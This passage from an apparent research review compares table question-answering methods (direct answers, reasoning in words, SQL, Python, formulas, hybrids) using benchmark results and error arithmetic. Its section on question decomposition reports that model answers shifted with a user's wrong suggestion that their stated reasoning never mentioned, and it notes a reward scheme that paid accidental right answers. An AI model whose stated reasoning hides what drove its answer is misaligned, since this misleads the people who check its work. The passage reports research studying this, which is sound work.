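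Zhang and colleagues asked 1,628 questions of both versions and had GPT-4o judge the answers. XiYan is an elaborate system that writes several SQL queries and chooses among them, here also with GPT-4o. Weaver is the hybrid that mixes SQL steps with model steps:

| Method | Clean tables | Text-heavy tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers directly | 45.37 | 41.93 |
| Model writes one SQL query | 69.14 | 38.65 |
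| XiYan | 69.55 | 24.08 |
| Weaver | 62.19 | 57.70 |

Writing SQL raised accuracy by about 24 points on clean tables. On text-heavy tables, the simpler SQL method scored 3 points lower than direct answering, and XiYan scored 18 points lower.

Some of these averages don't match the paper's more detailed results. Weaver would need about 69% on clean questions that involve several tables to average 62.19, but the paper elsewhere reports 33% for it on multi-table questions. The detailed results for the 1,035 single-table questions allow a safer comparison. On clean tables, GPT-4o answering directly averages 49.0%, the simpler SQL method 63.8% and Weaver 58.4%. On text-heavy tables, the averages are 45.8%, 41.9% and 53.2%. The three methods rank in the same order as in the table above, but SQL's lead over direct answering on clean tables is about 15 points instead of 24.

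The detailed results also show which questions SQL helps with. A long table here has at least 100 rows:

| Questions | Number | Clean, direct | Clean, SQL | Text-heavy, direct | Text-heavy, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, short table | 95 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 62.1 |
| Lookup, long table | 78 | 53.9 | 64.1 | 48.7 | 51.3 |
| Several operations, short table | 435 | 46.9 | 74.8 | 43.6 | 48.2 |
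| Several operations, long table | 258 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 20.5 | 38.0 |
| Several short tables | 427 | 53.4 | 83.4 | 50.8 | 34.0 |
| Several long tables | 166 | 19.9 | 71.7 | 16.9 | 30.7 |
| Lookup, short table, poor column names | 169 | 71.6 | 24.3 | 63.3 | 16.0 |

SQL has no accuracy advantage on simple lookups in short, clean tables. Its advantage grows to 28 points when the question needs several operations, and to 41 when the table is also long. One example question was which of several hundred users in a table was the youngest. SQL found the lowest age and returned the right ID, 7828. The models that read the table returned arbitrary large IDs, and H-STAR, another hybrid, output that the question was impossible to answer because so many values were missing.

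When facts are put into sentences, SQL still beats direct answering in four of the seven groups, including every group with long tables. Its overall loss on these text-heavy tables comes largely from the 427 questions about several short tables, where its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 34.0%. Without that group, the two methods are within 1.5 points of each other. SQL combines tables by matching rows on a shared value, which is hard when that value is inside a sentence.

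Accuracy probably falls more when a question depends on a deleted column. The team chose the columns at random, so some questions must have needed only intact columns.

The direct method was also at a disadvantage because its prompt told the model to answer without explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model that reasons before it answers, got the same prompt and scored 76.6% on questions that required several operations on clean, short tables, slightly above the SQL method. On long tables it scored 41.3%, against 62.6% for SQL. Better reasoning may therefore remove SQL's advantage on short tables sooner than on long ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the team didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro writing SQL.

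Poor column names seem to hurt SQL most of all. SQL scored 24.3% on tables with poor names, compared with 71.6% for GPT-4o and 86.4% for Weaver, which renames columns before it runs its queries. But these tables come from websites and the others from curated databases, so the names aren't the only difference. One of the web tables lists taxi fares and leaves the rest-day fare for 17:00 to 20:00 blank because it is the same as the weekday fare of 7 yuan. Language models filled in the missing fare correctly, while the SQL methods and the hybrids failed.

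### Words, Python and SQL on the same questions

Hyeon, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MATA*, had three open models answer 57,888 questions by reasoning in words, by writing Python and by writing SQL. The questions came from WikiTQ, TabFact and TabMWP, a set of mathematical word problems about small tables. These are the percentages that two of the models, each with 14 billion parameters, answered correctly:

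| Benchmark | Model | Words | Python | SQL | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTQ | Phi-4 | 70.9 | 55.7 | 36.2 | 81.8 |
| WikiTQ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.2 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 80.3 |
| TabFact | Phi-4 | 84.8 | 58.8 | 49.4 | 92.0 |
| TabFact | Qwen2.5-Coder | 78.7 | 65.6 | 49.1 | 91.0 |
| TabMWP | Phi-4 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 36.8 | 95.6 |
| TabMWP | Qwen2.5-Coder | 92.4 | 76.2 | 39.4 | 95.4 |

Reasoning in words was the most accurate method every time, including with the third model, CodeLlama, even though the models could revise a program up to three times and had only one attempt in words. The tables are small, averaging 162 cells in WikiTQ, 86 in TabFact and 11 in TabMWP, so a model can read them without much difficulty.

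Strict matching may exaggerate the gap. CodeLlama's SQL was correct on 289 of 20,729 TabFact statements (1.4%), although guessing would get about half right. Many queries must have failed or returned something other than the expected word, such as 1 instead of "true".

Programs also solved many questions that reasoning in words missed. With Qwen2.5-Coder on WikiTQ, at least one method was right on 80.3% of questions, 18 points more than reasoning in words alone. MATA, built by Hyeon and colleagues, tries to capture this gain by generating answers in different ways and using a small trained model to choose among them. Across ten language models, it averaged 45.1% on TableBench, a harder benchmark, compared with 32.2% for the best of three earlier systems. But when MATA picks an answer reasoned in words, the user has no executed steps to check.

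The best method depends on the model. Hyeon and colleagues tested 20 models on TableBench without letting them revise their code. Among those with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral did best with SQL, Qwen2.5 with words and Qwen2.5-Coder with Python. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 were much better at Python than smaller ones.

Training can change the order as well. In *Fortune* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the programs are spreadsheet formulas. The football statement could become `=COUNTIF(E2:E11,0)=4`, which counts the zeros in the column of opponents' points and tests whether there are four. Cao and colleagues trained two small models to answer with formulas and, separately, in words. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

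| Model | Words, before | Formulas, before | Words, after | Formulas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 41.47 | 13.16 | 65.17 | 68.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 51.93 | 36.13 | 66.46 | 68.48 |

Before training, the models scored 16 to 28 points lower with formulas than with the other method. After training, they scored 2 to 3 points higher with formulas. The early deficit therefore came mostly from a lack of skill with formulas, which small models had seldom been trained to use. With formulas, the trained Qwen model scored higher on financial calculations (69.2% against 64.8%) and lower on questions about airline reports (79.1% against 85.4%). The two methods were nearly equal on WikiTQ and TabFact.

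This kind of training doesn't necessarily make the steps sounder. After learning from examples, the model was trained by trial and error. It received a full reward for a right answer, a fifth of that for a formula that ran but gave a wrong answer, and nothing for a formula that failed to run. A formula that reached the right answer by accident therefore received the same reward as a correct one.

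### Fact-checking with SQL and Python tools

A model can also run programs and still give the answer itself. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same short instruction to check a claim against a table, using four methods: answering directly, reasoning in words, running SQL through a tool, or writing and running Python. With SQL or Python, a model could look at the results, run more code and then decide on a verdict.

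Two of the four test sets gave contrasting results. From TabFact, the team chose the harder statements. SciTab has 429 claims from papers on machine learning and language processing. The scores are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Model | TabFact, words | TabFact, SQL | TabFact, Python | SciTab, words | SciTab, SQL | SciTab, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 83.8 | 82.0 | 64.3 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
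| Qwen3-32B | 84.5 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 66.4 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 75.5 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 78.3 | 76.3 | 73.6 | 62.2 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.8 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 62.9 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 63.4 |

On TabFact, both tools helped the Qwen and GPT models and hurt the Gemma models. The SQL tool added 2 to 6 points where it helped. The smaller gains are uncertain for the GPT models because they were tested on only 400 statements. Direct answers scored 15 to 20 points below reasoning in words, so comparing the tools only with direct answers would greatly overstate their benefit.

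On SciTab, every model did better when reasoning in words than when using either tool. Many of the claims are vague, such as those that call a difference "significant", and the model has to decide what they mean before code can test them. Tool calls also failed often. Qwen3-32B used SQL on 90% of the claims, but only 42% of its tool calls ran successfully.

Du and colleagues narrowed the gap with a program that compares a model's successes and failures and adds rules to its prompt. With these rules, Qwen3-32B used SQL on only 35% of the claims, and its accuracy with the SQL tool rose from 61.5% to 66.2%. The same program raised its accuracy with Python from 58.0% to 69.2%, slightly above its best result when reasoning in words, 68.8%.

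The tools helped most with claims that had several parts. The SQL version could check the numbers one by one, whereas reasoning in words sometimes missed part of the claim or treated a lower error rate as a worse result. For simple claims, running code mainly added another chance of failure.

### Whether Python steps are as easy to check

Models can be less accurate when they write SQL than when they write Python. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) introduced DataGovBench, a benchmark of government data in which tables average about 210,000 rows. On its 145 questions with text answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.1% with SQL and 54.5% with Python, and GPT-4o scored 14.5% with SQL and 30.3% with Python. The SQL contained more syntax errors than the Python and used the wrong columns more often.

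The benchmark may favour Python. Its reference answers come from Python programs that language models wrote and people corrected. Some questions ask for a Python format such as a list of tuples (groups of values in parentheses), so strict matching could reject an SQL result that contains the right data.

*Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on BIRD, where the reference answers come from SQL. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 52.9% with SQL and 36.0% with Python, although the gap was smaller for stronger models. Python caught up with SQL when models could ask a simulated expert about unclear questions. The expert was another model that could see the reference query, so this result is a best case.

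In each study, the language used to produce the reference answers scored higher. A comparison by Cao and colleagues is more informative because they trained the same model in both Python and SQL and tested it on benchmarks created with neither. Python led SQL by 2.9 points on WikiTQ and 0.5 on TabFact, but by 27 on financial questions. Using SQL therefore need not lower accuracy much for the selecting and counting that POS does, but it can for longer calculations.

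Python can be just as faithful as SQL if the program reads the original table and its output is the answer. Du and colleagues found, however, that models often typed the table's values into the code themselves. For the football statement, such a program might be:

```python
opponents = [14, 0, 7, 0, 0, 6, 13, 6, 0, 13]
print(sum(points == 0 for points in opponents) == 4)
```

This prints `True`, which is correct. If the model had typed 0 instead of 7 for the Xavier game, the program would still have run, but it would have printed `False`. To catch the error, a reader would have to compare every number in the list with the table, which is impractical for a long table. An SQL step avoids this problem because the database reads the cells directly.

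Python programs also don't naturally divide into steps that each turn one table into another. A loop can change several variables many times, and a reader who sees only the final values can't tell where a mistake happened. A designer could limit each step to one operation on the loaded table, such as `table = table[table["opponents"] == 0]`, and show the result. Those steps would be about as easy to check as SQL steps, but they would lose some of the freedom that makes Python better at long calculations.

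Python can be easier to check than SQL in one respect. Hu and colleagues point out that databases follow built-in rules for empty cells and convert some data types automatically, while Python code often has to specify how to handle these cases. The Python code is longer, but a knowledgeable reader can see choices that SQL leaves unstated.

### Splitting questions into plain-text steps

A system can split a question into steps without running any code. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, mostly about general knowledge and science, and none involved tables.

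One question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model can split this into sub-questions about when each band formed, answer 1996 and 2004, and conclude yes. In one version of the method, it did all this in a single conversation. In another, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate conversation that didn't include the original question, then combined the answers.

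To test faithfulness, the team put a mistake into one step and checked whether the final answer changed. They also added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell. A large fall means the suggestion influenced the answer, even though the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake | Points lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
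| Reasoning in words | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 |
| Sub-questions, one conversation | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 |
| Sub-questions, separate conversations | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 |

Separate sub-questions made the reasoning more faithful on both tests but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. One reason is that a sub-question can depend on information from the original question. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them without fixing the problem.

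These figures describe a single model from 2023, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected that training might improve the trade-off. *ReFIne* (2025) pursues this by training models to state a plan and then follow it step by step, with another language model judging whether they do. The judge can check whether the text follows the plan, but not whether the text produced the answer.

*RFEval* (2026) changes a model's reasoning and checks how the answer changes. It found that a model can be accurate without being faithful, or the reverse. Average faithfulness ranged from 24% to 70% depending on the task, and was lowest on tasks whose steps depend closely on one another. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many reasoning models, could reduce faithfulness. The 2023 result therefore doesn't establish a general rate at which accuracy trades off against faithfulness.

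It also doesn't transfer directly to SQL. Even with separate sub-questions, a mistake changed only a third of the answers, because the model could ignore or correct a bad step when it combined the results. A database can't do either, so if a POS step wrongly removes a row, the final answer will be wrong unless it didn't depend on that row.

Splitting a question into plain-text steps leaves the model to do all the work with less context. When the steps are in SQL, software does the counting, sorting and arithmetic exactly. This can more than make up for the lost context when a question needs a lot of such work, which a question about two bands doesn't.

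### What execution gains and what it loses

Execution is more useful on long tables because a model has to read every relevant row correctly, while a database applies a condition equally well to short and long tables. Suppose a model counting scoreless games misreads one row in a thousand, and any misreading makes the count wrong. It would be right about 99% of the time on the ten-row football table but only 61% on a table of 500 rows.

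Execution also helps with arithmetic, for a similar reason. In an example from *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026), a model trained to answer table questions directly had all the numbers it needed for an average but answered 918.67, while the Python program returned the correct answer, 922. The need for exact arithmetic also helps explain why formulas did better than words on financial questions once the models had learned to write formulas.

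A program loses this advantage when it can't express what the question needs. The text-heavy tables contained the facts, but no longer in columns that a condition could test. The taxi table lacked a fact, which the reader had to infer from how such tables usually work. In both cases, a model can use its knowledge of language and the world, but it can also invent an answer. When the question was which citation supported a claim about the cancer drug alectinib, SQL returned nothing, the models made up a citation, and the hybrids found the right one in a text column.

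Errors also build up over a series of steps, just as failed commands do. If a plan has five steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.859$$

or about 86%. A model answering directly would have to be wrong more than 14% of the time before this plan was the better choice. The same arithmetic shows when atomic steps pay off. Two steps that are each right 97% of the time are together right about 94% of the time, so splitting one operation into two helps only if the original would have failed more than 6% of the time.

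Real errors often share a cause. If the points in the football table are stored as text, both the step that sorts them and the step that compares them may fail. When errors tend to occur together, more plans have no errors at all. If each of five steps is right 97% of the time, the chance that all five are right ranges from 85%, if no two failures occur in the same plan, to 97%, if all the failures occur in the same plans. Assuming independence gives about 86%, which is near the bottom of this range.

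If the 97% is each step's success rate when all the earlier steps were right, multiplying the rates gives the correct success rate for the whole plan, even if the steps are not independent. If researchers measure it over all plans, the rate also counts mistakes that a step inherited from earlier ones. Hasegawa and colleagues found that 8.7% of the errors they analysed in DataGovBench came from using a wrong earlier result, usually with otherwise correct code.

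DataGovBench also allows a rough check on whether errors are independent, because 116 of its 211 questions have several parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used with an agent that could repair its code, got 50.2% of the individual parts right. If errors were independent and every part equally hard, it would have got between 31% and 36% of the complete questions right, depending on how the parts are distributed across questions. It got 39.3%, which suggests that errors cluster in certain questions, but the one-part questions may have been easier.

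A plan can produce the right answer even when one of its steps is wrong. An unnecessary sort can fail without affecting a count, and a planner that is given each intermediate table can sometimes correct an earlier error. On true-or-false statements, a broken plan can also reach the right verdict by chance. If half of the broken five-step plans did so, about 93% of the answers would be correct, although only 86% of the plans were.
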